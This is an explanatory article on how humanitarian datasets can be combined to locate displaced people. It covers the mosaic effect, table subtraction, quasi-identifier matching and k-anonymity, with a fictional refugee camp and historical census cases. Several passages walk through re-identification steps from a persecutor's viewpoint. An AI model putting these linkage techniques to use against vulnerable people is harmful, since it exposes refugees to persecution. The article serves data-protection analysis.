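# How Aggregated Humanitarian Data Can Become a Targeting Tool When AI Combines It

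## What humanitarian data record and who holds them

Humanitarian data are data that organisations collect to plan or deliver aid. *Building data responsibility into humanitarian action* (Raymond, Al Achkar and colleagues, 2016) divides them by subject into the setting of a crisis, the people caught in it and their needs, and the work of those trying to help. They range from one refugee's fingerprints to the coordinates of every clinic in a country, and include lists of aid agencies' own staff. Agencies guard some of these data closely but publish much of the rest, because organisations working in the same district need to know what the others are doing. The people in the records have often fled someone, and the data that agencies use to bring them food may also help that person or group find them.

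Mara Oren, 38, belongs to a minority in the fictional state of Veldia, whose army is clearing the minority's villages. She has walked to Dorra, a camp in neighbouring Sarn, with her husband, her mother and three children aged fourteen, seven and three. A clerk from UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, records the family's names, ages and home village, photographs them, and notes that Mara's mother can hardly walk. The clerk's application works offline and later synchronises with a central database called proGres. UNHCR's *Planning and Preparing Registration and Identity Management Systems* describes proGres as the backbone for individual data in most of the agency's field operations. According to UNHCR, everyone aged five or over also gives ten fingerprints, images of both irises and a photograph of the face, so the three-year-old is the only one in the family without a biometric record.

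A second organisation, the World Food Programme (WFP), supplies the food. UNHCR (2025) says it shares registration data with partners for this purpose, under its data protection rules. On distribution day Mara puts a finger on a reader, and the software matches her print to the register and adds her household to a running report of who has collected what. That month the fourteen-year-old tells a social worker that a man in the next block frightens her, and the social worker opens a child-protection file. A few weeks later an interviewer with a phone asks Mara how many meals the household ate yesterday, who is ill, and whether they mean to move on, without recording any names.

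In the next set of records, the Orens appear only as part of a total. Aid organisations log their deliveries in a shared tracking system such as UNHCR's RAIS, which donors also use. UNHCR notes that several major donors require it in their agreements with partners. An official in a donor capital reads in one row of a table that 2,140 households in Dorra received flour and cash in March. A public map shows Dorra as a dot with a population figure, and a second dot marks the clinic where the grandmother goes.

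### Records, tables and the words for them

The interviewer's file is microdata, meaning data with one record per person or household. The donor's row is aggregate data, meaning counts or averages over groups or areas, with no individual records. Removing names from microdata does not make it anonymous, because the remaining answers include quasi-identifiers, which are attributes such as age, sex or home district that do not identify anyone alone but may in combination. The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA), gives the example of a 24-year-old widow in a particular camp, who may be the only one there. Naming her requires auxiliary data, which is outside information used to interpret or link a dataset, such as a neighbour's memory or a voter roll.

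| Kind of data | An entry might read (invented) | Usual holders | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and biometrics | Mara Oren, 38, from Lower Tesk; ten fingerprints, two irises | UNHCR, WFP, IOM, host states | No |
| Needs survey | Household of six, head aged 38, one member cannot walk, two meals yesterday | UN agencies, NGOs, survey organisations | Sometimes, without names |
| Displacement count | Dorra camp: 11,300 refugees from Veldia | UNHCR, IOM | Mostly |
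| Facility coordinates | Clinic, with latitude and longitude | Mapping projects, health agencies | Mostly |
| Protection case notes | Girl, 14, afraid of a man in block C | UNHCR, UNICEF, NGOs | No |
| Staff list | Driver, Sarnese national, identity number, phone | The employer, sometimes the authorities | No |

The last column is less certain than it looks, especially for needs surveys. UNHCR alone has recorded over 48 million submissions in Kobo, a tool for collecting survey answers on a phone. Organisations routinely remove names and identity numbers before sharing survey files, but the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data warns that answers about disability or gender-based violence can remain, some of them in free-text fields where an interviewer may have typed anything.

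Aid agencies have little control over whether facility coordinates become public. The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data's *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* (2026) reports that up-to-date locations of health facilities and schools are available for all 22 crises in its core review, and credits a crowd-sourced mapping project that works from satellite images. Even if the agency that runs the clinic near Dorra kept its own list private, the clinic would still be on the map. The same public collection includes lists of which organisations work in which district and what kind of work they do there.

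Staff lists get less attention than refugee registers, although a local driver or nurse may face the same dangers as refugees. Israel has required aid organizations to provide their workers' personal information to get access to Gaza and the West Bank, Goldberg and Loy reported in The New Humanitarian in June 2026.

### The holders

UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026) counts 28.5 million refugees under the agency's mandate and 9 million asylum-seekers. National authorities and UNHCR had individually registered 86% of refugees and asylum-seekers across 105 countries by 2025, according to UNHCR's *Access to territory, registration and documentation* (2026). The agency's biometric system held records on at least 13 million people in early 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric program facilitates cash aid delivery to 39K Afghan returnees*. UNHCR supported 1.9 million new registrations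 in 2025, down from 2.7 million the year before, because funding shortfalls cut its registration capacity by almost half. It also had less capacity to check old entries, so the registers are becoming outdated.

Host governments often hold records on the same people. UNHCR can give them access to proGres, and in many countries it is handing registration over to the state altogether. Since 2016, host governments have also asked more than twenty WFP country offices to supply WFP's register technology or help build something similar.

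That register, SCOPE, stores personal and household data and manages the transfer of food, cash and vouchers. WFP's *Internal Audit of SCOPE* (2021) reports that it held almost 63.8 million identities at the end of November 2020 and was used in 68 of the 85 countries where WFP was present. WFP was actively managing 20.2 million beneficiaries through it, so the database also held more than 40 million identities that WFP was not actively managing there.

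The count is now six years old, but WFP does not seem to have published a newer one, and Goldberg and Loy still relied on it in June 2026. The current number is probably higher. SCOPE began mainly as a system for cash and vouchers. WFP's *Review of SCOPE In-Kind Rollout* (2025) describes its extension to sacks of food, which was complete in Ethiopia by mid-2025 and under way in seventeen other countries. WFP also registers people outside SCOPE. In Gaza, two million people registered in 2025 through an online application called People Portal, according to a WFP article that allAfrica (2026) republished. Intruders broke into People Portal in May 2026.

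The non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that hand out the food also handle much of the data. WFP contracted 977 of them in 2021, and their work reached 105 million people. The audit WFP (2023) found that these partners kept beneficiary data in a mixture of SCOPE, local databases, spreadsheets and paper. Many of the sixteen partners in the sample had no information security or privacy policy. The Orens' entry on the ration list might therefore be in both WFP's central database and a spreadsheet on a field officer's laptop, with quite different levels of protection.

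The UN's migration agency, IOM, counts displaced people, including those who have fled without crossing a border. It also keeps a biometric register. Biometric Update's *IOM and WFP share biometric data to improve efficiency of aid* describes how the two agencies connected that register to WFP's SCOPE system in South Sudan to remove duplicate registrations. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose work includes tracing people separated from their families by war, held sensitive information on at least 515,000 people in 2022.

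Private companies supply some of the technology. In Jordan, refugees can buy food in camp supermarkets and withdraw cash from Cairo Amman Bank machines by looking into an iris scanner. A system called IrisGuard lets the payment providers check their identities against the iris records. Palantir, an American data analytics company and military contractor, supports the platform on which WFP combines data from its systems.

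### The Humanitarian Data Exchange

Much of the public material is on the Humanitarian Data Exchange (HDX), an open platform that OCHA runs for finding and sharing data across crises. HDX has 217 active contributing organisations and almost 20,000 datasets, which users downloaded 3.4 million times in 2025. Its terms of service forbid personal data but allow survey microdata. An organisation that thinks a dataset is too sensitive to publish can use a feature called HDX Connect to post only a description and release the data on request.

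OCHA wants humanitarian data to be detailed and easy to combine. For its core collection, it asks for subnational figures in common file formats, with place codes or coordinates, or at least in a form that can be joined to another dataset that defines the places. Relief planners need such data to see that a district has many hungry people and no clinic. It also helps anyone trying to combine datasets to learn what none of them discloses alone, which is known as the mosaic effect. Contributors do withhold some data. The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data leaves Ethiopia, Myanmar, Palestine and Venezuela out of its tally of data on humanitarian needs because those figures either do not exist or are too sensitive to share.

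The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data's *HDX Year in Review 2025* reports 5.8 million unique users for 2025, up from 1.4 million, and attributes the jump to automated traffic. The number of people downloading files by hand grew by nearly 10 percent. Some of this automated traffic comes from crawlers gathering material to train language models. Some may come from AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as web search or a database. The Centre notes that software that browses the web for a user is hard to tell from a human visitor, so OCHA cannot say with much confidence who or what is visiting the site.

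### Why agencies collect so much

Aid agencies share records partly to catch duplicate claims, because if one household registers twice, another may go without. WFP's Building Blocks platform lets 159 organisations see what aid a person has already received. In an article on allAfrica, WFP estimates that the platform has saved US$288 million since 2022 in aid that would otherwise have gone out unintentionally, more than US$270 million of it in Ukraine. Even if that estimate is too high, the sum is large for a sector that is cutting staff.

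Planning also requires data, and having too little causes its own harm. The international system for classifying food crises declared famine in both Sudan and the Gaza Strip in 2025, which required people on the ground to ask households what they eat. In Somalia, IOM collected displacement data across the whole country in 2024 but now expects to do so in only four or five places. The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data fears that agencies will miss new emergencies as a result.

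Aid workers use "targeting" to mean choosing who receives help. WFP's auditors, for example, use "targeted and authorised individuals" to mean people entitled to a ration. Hostile targeting, by contrast, is the use of data to find people in order to attack, arrest, deport or persecute them.

Accountability to donors and auditors also leads agencies to record more about the people they help. In June 2023, WFP suspended its relief and refugee assistance across Ethiopia after allegations that people were diverting food. It then set worldwide assurance standards. One requires WFP to know, at the end of every distribution cycle, who did and did not receive their assistance. Another requires it to follow food from origin to distribution, which WFP interprets as digitally tracking both the food and the identities of the people who receive it. From January 2026, WFP records food as an expense only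 when it reaches beneficiaries, and in September 2025 its executive director ordered the rollout of systems to support this change, including the SCOPE extension. WFP's *Annex IV B* reports more than 50,000 interviews with beneficiaries in 2025 to check that the aid arrived. These measures are meant to ensure that food reaches the people it was intended for, but each one has also added to the records about them.

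### People who can seldom refuse

Mara Oren cannot refuse to register without risking her food aid, because WFP hands out food against the register that UNHCR's clerk filled in. In May 2023 UNHCR told Rohingya refugees in two camps in Bangladesh to update their biometrics, and warned that those who did not comply would lose access to humanitarian supplies. Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugees off food aid list* reports that about 400 refugees, or 400 families (it gives both), were left off the list. Consent under such terms means little, and agencies do not always record it. WFP found that its NGO partners had weak practices for obtaining and documenting informed consent.

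Displaced people also differ from ordinary data subjects in what their adversary may already have. Veldia issued Mara's identity card and registered her children's births. Its officials can search the civil registry for a woman of 38 from Lower Tesk with children of fourteen, seven and three, and find her name. A thief who steals a shop's customer survey has to look elsewhere for auxiliary data of that quality. Some persecutors are militias, which may have no registry, though one that captures a town hall may get the files.

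Refugees who cross a border can come back within reach of their home country's records when they return. Nearly 4.4 million refugees returned to their countries in 2025, over 90 percent of them to Afghanistan, Syria and Sudan, and UNHCR notes that many went back under adverse circumstances. People displaced inside their own country remain within reach of its records throughout.

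## How combining datasets reveals what none shows alone

A hostile official can learn something about the people in a register without stealing it. Two published tables can be enough if one counts people whom the other leaves out. This is the mosaic effect, an idea from American secrecy law, where the government used it to protect its intelligence work.

### From secrecy law to open data

In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the US government sought to stop Victor Marchetti, a former CIA employee, from publishing what he knew about the agency without its permission. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held him to the secrecy agreement he had signed. Chief Judge Haynsworth added that a fact that looks trivial to an outsider may matter a great deal to someone who knows many other facts. He therefore thought that judges, as outsiders, should not review what the CIA classifies.

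The mosaic metaphor dates from the D.C. Circuit's *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War wanted the National Security Agency (NSA) to disclose whether it had intercepted their international messages. Judge Robb refused, explaining that a foreign government that had corresponded with several of the plaintiffs could compare those whose messages the NSA had acquired with those whose messages it had missed. The government could then work out which circuits the agency was monitoring. He wrote that intelligence gathering was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work.

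In these cases the mosaic was a reason to keep information secret. Checking for it became a routine part of publishing data in 2013, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was pressing federal agencies to release more. Its memorandum *M-13-13* required agencies to consider first whether a dataset that looked harmless could identify someone or threaten security when combined with other public data. In January 2025 OMB replaced that memorandum with *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018*, which remains in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance*. Under the new memorandum, agencies must take account of public data in any medium and from any source, and must reassess the risk before each new release. If they are still in doubt after weighing the risks, they should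 publish.

Humanitarian organisations took the term "mosaic effect" from law. Carol McInerney studied the effect in 2020 as a fellow of the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data. She borrowed her definition from David Pozen's 2005 article on secrecy law in the *Yale Law Journal*. At the time of her study, staff at the Humanitarian Data Exchange (HDX) checked each dataset for personal or sensitive information, but the Centre acknowledged that they did not assess what several datasets might disclose together.

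### Subtraction, intersection and maps

The simplest way to combine two tables is to subtract one from the other. Suppose a relief agency publishes counts of households headed by women in Block C of Dorra, the fictional camp in Sarn. A second organisation publishes the same counts but leaves out families from Tesk because a separate programme serves them. Tesk is a district that Veldia's army is clearing.

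| Block C, households headed by women (invented) | All | Excluding Tesk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 47 | 46 | 1 |
| People living in them | 212 | 207 | 5 |
| Households with a child under five | 31 | 30 | 1 |

Exactly one of these households comes from Tesk, and it has five members, including at least one small child. A public map of the camp shows Block C as a rectangle of 160 shelters, so someone looking for families from Tesk in a camp of 11,300 people now knows roughly where to find one.

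Publishers often withhold small counts, such as those below ten. Neither organisation's table contains a count that small, so both would pass this check. The count of one appears only when one table is subtracted from the other, and whoever approved the second table would have had to know about the first to see it.

Averages can reveal a single household's details in the same way if the publisher gives enough decimal places. Suppose the two organisations publish only the mean household size, as 4.51 and 4.50. Multiplying each mean by its number of households and subtracting gives 47 × 4.51 − 46 × 4.50 = 4.97. Rounding could have changed that result by at most 0.47, so the household must have five members. If both means are published as 4.5, the same calculation gives 4.5 with a possible error of 4.65, so the household could have one to nine members.

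Subtraction works only if both tables count the same households, in the same block, by the same definition and on the same day. If the second organisation counted a week later and one woman had since moved out, the difference would still be one, but the conclusion about Tesk would be false. Humanitarian tables often differ in their dates and definitions. This gives some protection, but it can also lead a searcher to pick out the wrong family.

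McInerney's account for the Centre for Humanitarian Data contains an example of intersecting categories, also set in an invented camp. Three residents are aged 70 or older. All residents aged 65 or older are Muslim. The oldest man is between 60 and 64. Everyone aged 65 or older must therefore be a Muslim woman, including the three oldest residents. Only the first fact is a small count. A reviewer looking for small numbers would probably not flag the other two, which describe a whole age group and a maximum age.

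*Threat Modelling for Geodata in the Humanitarian Context* (2023) explains that coordinates, addresses and administrative boundaries can link otherwise unrelated datasets. Analysts guess at wealth from the buildings and roof types in a satellite image. A household survey adds income and health for the same area, and mobile phone records show where its people go when they leave. Planners want this combined data before a flood to see which homes are exposed and which families could not cope. The same data would show a hostile party where families of a particular group live and which way they went when they left.

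The same paper describes a humanitarian project that tracked a conflict in Sudan by analysing successive satellite images. Its analysts recognised military vehicles by their size and settlements by their clusters of houses, and shared their findings in near real time. Raymond and colleagues later reviewed the project and concluded that it might unintentionally have given intelligence to the fighting parties. The evidence didn't establish that it had, but the project shows that a map can be militarily useful even if it contains little personal data.

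### What two studies of HDX found

Whether real humanitarian files fit together as neatly as these invented ones is an empirical question. The OCHA Centre made a start on it with the Technical University of Delft, whose master's students examined more than 200 HDX datasets about a single crisis. Their starting point was a list of four "linkage attacks", meaning ways in which someone might join datasets to learn something new:

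- matching two databases on several shared variables, such as two agencies' surveys of the same refugees;
- looking up a particular person about whom the searcher already knows something, such as a date of arrival;
- identifying any person at all, to embarrass the organisation that published the data;
- finding a group, as insurgents might if they wanted to recruit men of a certain age.

The students tried the first and the last of these. They also drew a network of the datasets and treated its densest parts as the areas where disclosure was most likely. The Centre for Humanitarian Data described this method in its summary but did not report how many groups or records the students matched, so the study is better evidence that the question can be studied than of how large the risk is.

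McInerney analysed more than 400 datasets from one humanitarian response and built a network connecting any two that shared a column header. Of these, 377, or over 90%, shared at least one header with another dataset. Her prototype, the Data Environment Mapping Tool, draws such a network for any country or topic on HDX. When a user adds a new dataset, it appears as a red dot with lines to all the existing datasets that share its variables. Someone about to publish a dataset can then see which few others deserve a closer look. This saves a good deal of work, because 400 datasets form almost 80,000 possible pairs.

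The 90% figure is easy to misread because the tool connects files based only on their variable names, not the data in them. It draws a line between two files that both have a column called "district", even if they concern different people in different years. A high figure also partly reflects that contributors have done what OCHA asked and made their data easy to combine.

To get past that limit, McInerney ran a small number of household surveys from one crisis through an open-source record linkage program, which compares records across files and proposes which ones concern the same household. She found a number of pairs "very likely referring to the same household". Each survey had asked some questions that the other had not, so she knew more about those households than either file contained. This is the most direct evidence in either study, and it came from files without names. But she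 did not publish how many pairs she found or how many households she compared, and without a list of true matches she could not measure how often the program was wrong.

### Joining aid records with welfare records

A searcher can use more than humanitarian datasets. Governments run social protection systems, such as pensions and cash grants for poor households, and aid agencies increasingly want people to move onto them when an emergency ends. That usually requires the agency and the government to share detailed records. In *The mosaic effect*, an analysis for the International Committee of the Red Cross blog, Capotosto argues that sharing these records creates a new risk because outsiders can combine them with data that neither partner controls.

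Capotosto's main example is a set of trip records that New York's taxi commission released without names, licence plates or medallion numbers. A private citizen compared the drivers' idle periods with the times of the five daily Muslim prayers and picked out drivers whose breaks coincided with them. Prayer times are public, but nobody at the commission would have thought of them as a dataset. Capotosto doesn't say how many of these drivers were Muslim, and some may have taken breaks at those times for other reasons.

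Capotosto then imagines the same method applied to displaced people who receive aid on prepaid debit cards. Each withdrawal creates a record of its time and place. Someone with the card records could compare them with prayer times and mosque locations, and food purchases might suggest a religious diet. The bank or mobile network operator holds these records and may share them with the government, whatever the aid agency has promised. She suggests that agencies consider this risk before choosing cash, and hand out goods instead where it is too great.

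The debit card example is hypothetical, and Capotosto did not join any aid and welfare records herself. Her analysis still exposes a gap in McInerney's tool, which covers only what is on HDX. The tool would have shown no link between a card programme and a prayer timetable, and it cannot account for datasets that do not exist yet. Joining such records is plausible. *Threat Modelling for Geodata in the Humanitarian Context* points to Malawi, where planners have already combined social protection data with geographic data.

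### Hostile targeting without names

The taxi and debit card examples end with a guess about a group, which may be all a persecutor wants. Someone who intends to shell a settlement, block the road to it or conscript its young men does not need the residents' names. A table showing that 96% of a village's households speak a minority language contains no personal data in the usual sense, but it can make every household there a target, including the 4% who speak another language.

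Such data are group-identifying, meaning they single out a group without naming anyone. In the literature they are called demographically identifiable information. Nathaniel Raymond's definition, which the geodata paper adopts, covers any data that could be used, alone or in combination, to classify, identify or track named or unnamed people by factors such as ethnicity, religion, age, health, location or occupation.

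Almost everything on HDX meets that definition, including most of the tables that relief planners depend on, so the definition does little to help decide what to withhold. In *The Dark Side of Numbers*, a study of how states have misused population statistics, Seltzer and Anderson (2001) offer a more practical test. They distinguish tables for large areas from mesodata, aggregate figures for areas so small that someone could use them to conduct operations on the ground. Whether a figure counts as mesodata depends on the place and on what the user intends. The number of minority residents in a small village may be enough to act on, but someone would first need to break down a large city's total by neighbourhood or block.

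Errors also matter less to someone looking for a group than to someone matching individual records. A false match is worthless to a researcher, but a militia that burns a village based on a census table may not much care that some of the houses belonged to other people.

Rwanda's population register, a legacy of Belgian colonial rule, classified everyone by ethnicity. Local offices sent the capital monthly totals for each administrative area and annual lists of residents by name. According to Seltzer and Anderson, the organisers of the 1994 genocide used information from this system to plan and carry out killings. They caution that nobody had yet established the register's role in detail, so it is unclear how much the totals and the lists each contributed.

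### The census tables of 1942

The role of small-area tables is clearer in the United States during the Second World War, when the government removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast and interned them. The census law of the time barred the Census Bureau from publishing anything that identified an individual. It also prohibited using anyone's census information to their detriment.

Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau issued the first of a series of special releases on people of Japanese ancestry, based on the race question in the 1940 census. In January 1942 it supplied counts for individual census tracts, which are roughly the size of a neighbourhood. In late February it sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior statisticians, to San Francisco to help the military remove Japanese Americans. It also provided maps showing how many Japanese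 Americans lived on each city block.

None of these tables contained a name. Kenneth Prewitt, who directed the Bureau from 1998 to 2001, says in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that the tables "revealed no one's individual identity" but did show the authorities which blocks to go to. The block map in the Dorra example also shows which blocks to go to. A soldier who knows that a block has eleven Japanese American residents can find them by knocking on doors. Anderson and Seltzer, in *Discussion*, a 2006 reply to a Census Bureau official's account of these events, write that such uses turn a statistical system into one for military surveillance. They do not estimate how much longer the removal would have taken without the tables, and the government might well have carried it out anyway.

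The Bureau also released individual records, but later and under a different law. Its director, J. C. Capt, had been trying since early 1941 to open them to the intelligence agencies. In January 1942 he told an advisory committee that he would help the defence authorities check on individuals if they wanted the names of missing Japanese Americans. Congress made this possible that March by passing the Second War Powers Act, which suspended census confidentiality until 1947. According to the Los Angeles Times (2007), the Secret Service asked in August 1943 for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington while investigating reported threats against President Roosevelt. The Bureau supplied names and addresses within seven days.

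Historians took decades to prove this. Seltzer and Anderson wrote in 2001 that no definitive evidence of such a release had emerged, and in 2006 that the question was still unresolved. The Bureau had no record of one, but they eventually found copies of the correspondence in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. The Bureau had apologised in 2000, but only for sharing the aggregate data.

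People often treat the two episodes as one, but the earlier release of tract tables is the more troubling precedent for organisations that publish anonymous tables. The 1943 list covered one city, and Congress had to suspend the confidentiality law first. The Bureau handed over the tract tables while that law was still in force, and the Army used them to help expel people along the whole West Coast. Seltzer and Anderson describe a general agreement that handing over the tables violated the spirit of the law, if not its letter.

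The practice continued after the war. In 2003 the Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security 2000 census tables of Arab Americans by ancestry and postal code. The department said it needed them to choose languages for airport signs, which Anderson and Seltzer call "patently absurd". They do not establish what the department did with the tables.

### Often invoked, seldom measured

Any fact might combine with some other fact, so anyone who wants to withhold a document can appeal to the mosaic effect, and it is very hard to prove them wrong. Pozen made this complaint about the US government in a 2005 article. His abstract, reproduced in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, accepts the theory as essentially valid but argues that agencies have applied it in unfalsifiable ways. He told WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* that he knew of only one freedom-of-information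 case in which anyone had successfully rebutted it. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, also finds the idea uncontroversial as a description of the world, but notes that people usually offer it as an argument. An aid agency could abuse it too, for example to avoid publishing figures that show where its deliveries failed.

The complaint does not apply to the arithmetic. If two tables cover the same households except one, anyone can check what they disclose. But nobody seems to know how many published humanitarian tables have this property. Researchers could take every public table for one crisis, identify the pairs in which one population contains the other, subtract them, and count how often only a handful of people remain. They could then check a sample of the results against a register, under strict controls. The Delft students and McInerney found datasets that might be worth comparing,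 and McInerney linked a few, but neither study published a rate.

Measurement has been slow elsewhere as well. In Route Fifty's *Worried about security?* (2014), an interviewee named McClure called predicting the mosaic effect "a very young science" and said that most US agencies had checked only their own data before posting them. Nine years later, *Threat Modelling for Geodata in the Humanitarian Context* still described research on the mosaic effect in humanitarian work as nascent. Part of the trouble is that a full assessment would have to consider public data from any source, as OMB sensibly instructs, and no agency can check all of it.

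There is even less evidence about who is combining these datasets. McInerney thought it impossible to know whether malicious actors were doing so, and neither she nor Capotosto documents a case in which someone combined public files from HDX to find and harm people. In the United States and Rwanda, the authorities had the state's own population data and did not have to assemble scattered downloads. Those cases are good evidence that small-area tables can help persecutors, but much weaker evidence of how often open humanitarian data will. An agency that withholds a table because it could be combined with other data should therefore be able to tell at least a confidential reviewer which other dataset it is worried about and whom the two together would expose.

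## How a person is picked out of records without names

Each row of microdata describes one person or household, so picking someone out doesn't require subtracting one table from another. Re-identification means linking a row to a particular person. In the survey file from Dorra, Mara Oren's row describes a 38-year-old woman from Tesk district with children aged 14, 7 and 3, a mother who can hardly walk, and a plan to go home in the spring.

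### From a row to a name

An official in Veldia, the state Mara fled, would start by choosing quasi-identifiers, which for his purpose must be survey answers that also appear in a source with names. He can't use what the family ate yesterday, but he can use sex, year of birth, home district and children, which Veldia's civil registry lists. An agency that wants to publish the survey has to work out which answers someone could match in this way. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Selecting Your Key Variables* explains that this requires assumptions about what data other people hold.

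He then looks for rare combinations of those answers. Tesk may have hundreds of 38-year-old women, but very few with children aged 14, 7 and 3.

Next he matches the rare rows to his auxiliary data. Latanya Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) explains this step using American hospital records. Many states shared files that gave each patient's postcode, birth date and sex but no name. For twenty dollars, Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the same three details plus the names and addresses of 54,805 voters. Joining the two files on those details links voters' names to patients' diagnoses.

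Finally, he has to check the match, because the row could belong to another woman whose details are wrong in the registry or missing from it. He can see whether a second candidate fits almost as well, or compare an answer he has not yet used, such as the one about the mother who can hardly walk.

### k-anonymity

K-anonymity is the usual measure of how well a file resists this search. A file is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers appears in at least k records. In a 5-anonymous file, anyone who looks up a 38-year-old woman from Tesk finds either no rows or at least five. A record whose combination appears nowhere else in the file violates 2-anonymity, and the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Run the Disclosure Risk Assessment* calls it unique.

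Even a large k can leave people exposed. Suppose five rows match Mara, and all five women say they will return to Tesk in the spring. The official learns her plans without knowing which row is hers. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Statistical Disclosure Control* (2019) calls this "attribute disclosure" and reserves "identity disclosure" for linking a known person to the right record.

### A camp of 40,000

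How many people are unique depends mostly on how many combinations the columns allow. Take Halm, a second fictional camp in Sarn, with 40,000 residents. A file gives each resident's sex (2 values), age in years (60), block (50) and district of origin (20). That makes 2 × 60 × 50 × 20 = 120,000 combinations, or three for every resident. If residents fell into them evenly and at random, the chance that none of the other 39,999 shared a particular resident's combination would be

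(1 − 1/120,000)^39,999 ≈ exp(−40,000/120,000) ≈ 0.72.

About 72% of the camp, or 28,700 people, would be unique. The expression is a special case of a formula that Golle proved for birthdays in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006). Cook applied the same reasoning to an American postcode of 25,000 people and got about 64%, close to the 63% that Golle estimated from census data. Real people are not spread evenly, so some of that agreement must be luck.

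| Columns in Halm's file | Combinations | People per combination | Share unique if evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, age in years, block | 6,000 | 6.7 | 0.1% |
| The same, plus district of origin | 120,000 | 0.33 | 72% |
| Sex, 6 age bands, 10 zones, 5 regions of origin | 600 | 67 | Practically none |

Adding the district of origin raises the number of unique residents from about 50 to 28,700. Each extra column multiplies the number of possible combinations, while the number of residents stays the same. Broader categories make fewer residents unique, but they also remove detail that planners may need.

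Most surveys cover only some of the residents, which gives respondents some protection. Suppose interviewers question 2,000 people in Halm and publish their answers in the broader categories. About 71 respondents will have a combination of answers that no one else in the file shares. But each of them has about 66 neighbours in the camp who would have given the same answers, so someone who picks a matching name from a list of residents has roughly a 1 in 67 chance of being right. The International Household Survey Network (IHSN) calls such a record a sample unique and points out that no one can tell from the survey alone whether the combination is also unique in the population.

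Statisticians therefore have to estimate population uniqueness, and their estimates can be poor. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* describes earlier methods as both overestimating and underestimating it by unpredictably large amounts. With a full census, researchers can check uniqueness directly. *Releasing survey microdata with exact cluster locations and additional privacy safeguards* (2022) did this with Costa Rica's 2011 census and found that up to roughly 70% of survey respondents could be unique in the population, even when the survey's locations had been blurred.

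Registration lists lack the protection of sampling, because anyone who is unique in the full list is unique among everyone UNHCR has registered in the place it covers. *Differentially Private Synthetic Microdata*, Kohli's guide for UNHCR, treats registration data as a full enumeration, and UNHCR publishes only artificial records modelled on the real ones.

### Rare people in uneven populations

Residents of a real camp are never spread evenly across the combinations. In Halm's detailed file, this lowers the number who are unique, because residents crowd into the common combinations, so at most 72% are unique. In the broader file, it raises the number. Suppose only 12 of the 40,000 residents come from Karsk, one of the five regions. If they are scattered across the camp, they are spread over 120 possible combinations of sex, age band and zone, and about 11 of the 12 will be unique. If all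 12 live in one zone, only about five will be unique, but the file will show where everyone from Karsk lives.

Looking at one column at a time does not reveal people who stand out only when columns are combined. In one of Sweeney's invented tables, six of twelve patients are white and five are women, but only one is a white woman. She also gives real cases from the 1990 census, including a town in Illinois that had only two Black women. Golle found that the risk of being identified by sex, location and full date of birth was fairly flat up to the age of 50 and then rose quickly, because there are fewer old people. By that measure, Mara's mother is easier to pick out than Mara.

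Averages hide the problem almost completely. A resident's risk is one divided by the number of residents who share the same combination, so the risks of everyone who shares a combination add up to one. Halm has 40,000 residents and at most 600 combinations, so its average risk cannot exceed 600/40,000, or 1.5%. The HDX team generally treats a file as safe to publish if its average risk is below 3%. Halm's file would pass, even though eleven people from Karsk have a risk of 100%.

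The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Read the Assessment Results* warns about this weakness. Pouye and Sahlu write that HDX staff also look at individual scores to make sure nobody has a particularly high one. The check of individual scores is the one that would protect the people from Karsk.

### From 87% of Americans to four points on a map

Sweeney's best-known result, based on summaries of the 1990 census, is that 87% of Americans (216 million out of 248 million) were probably unique by postcode, sex and full date of birth. When Golle repeated the estimate, he got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could not explain the gap because he lacked details of her method, but he suspected the 1990 postcode data, which grouped ages into five-year bands. His lower estimate is the better one to use because he set out his method so that others could replicate it.

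Golle's other results matter more for aid surveys, which often record age in years. When he replaced the full date of birth with the year alone, the share of Americans whose combination of details was unique fell from 63% to 0.2%. Half of those under 50 shared their sex, postcode and birth year with about 200 people or more. In a camp survey, a smaller geographic area and the district of origin can narrow the group down when the birthday is missing. A block in Halm has 800 residents, far fewer than a typical American postcode in Cook's example.

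A record can be unique without being enough to name the person it describes. Sweeney later tried to name volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, a collection of DNA data, and Schneier (2013) summarised the result in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*. Of 1,130 volunteers, about 579 had given their postcode, birth date and sex. Sweeney named 241 of them using voter rolls and other public records. The project confirmed 97% of those names, counting nicknames as correct. This figure is her precision, the share of claimed matches that are right. Her recall, the share of true matches that she found, was about 40%, so even with good American records she could not name most of the people whose details she had.

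Searchers can identify a person without demographic columns if a file records enough of what people do. In 2006 Netflix published over 100 million film ratings from 480,189 subscribers without their names. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, found that eight ratings with dates were enough to identify 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. The researchers also used public reviews on the Internet Movie Database to find the Netflix records of known users.

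Netflix had argued that nobody could be sure of a match because it had published records for only a fraction of its subscribers. To address this, Narayanan and Shmatikov scored every record against what the searcher knew, giving more weight to rarely rated films. They accepted the highest-scoring record only if it beat the second-highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations. When they deleted the correct record to test this rule, the search usually returned no match instead of the wrong person.

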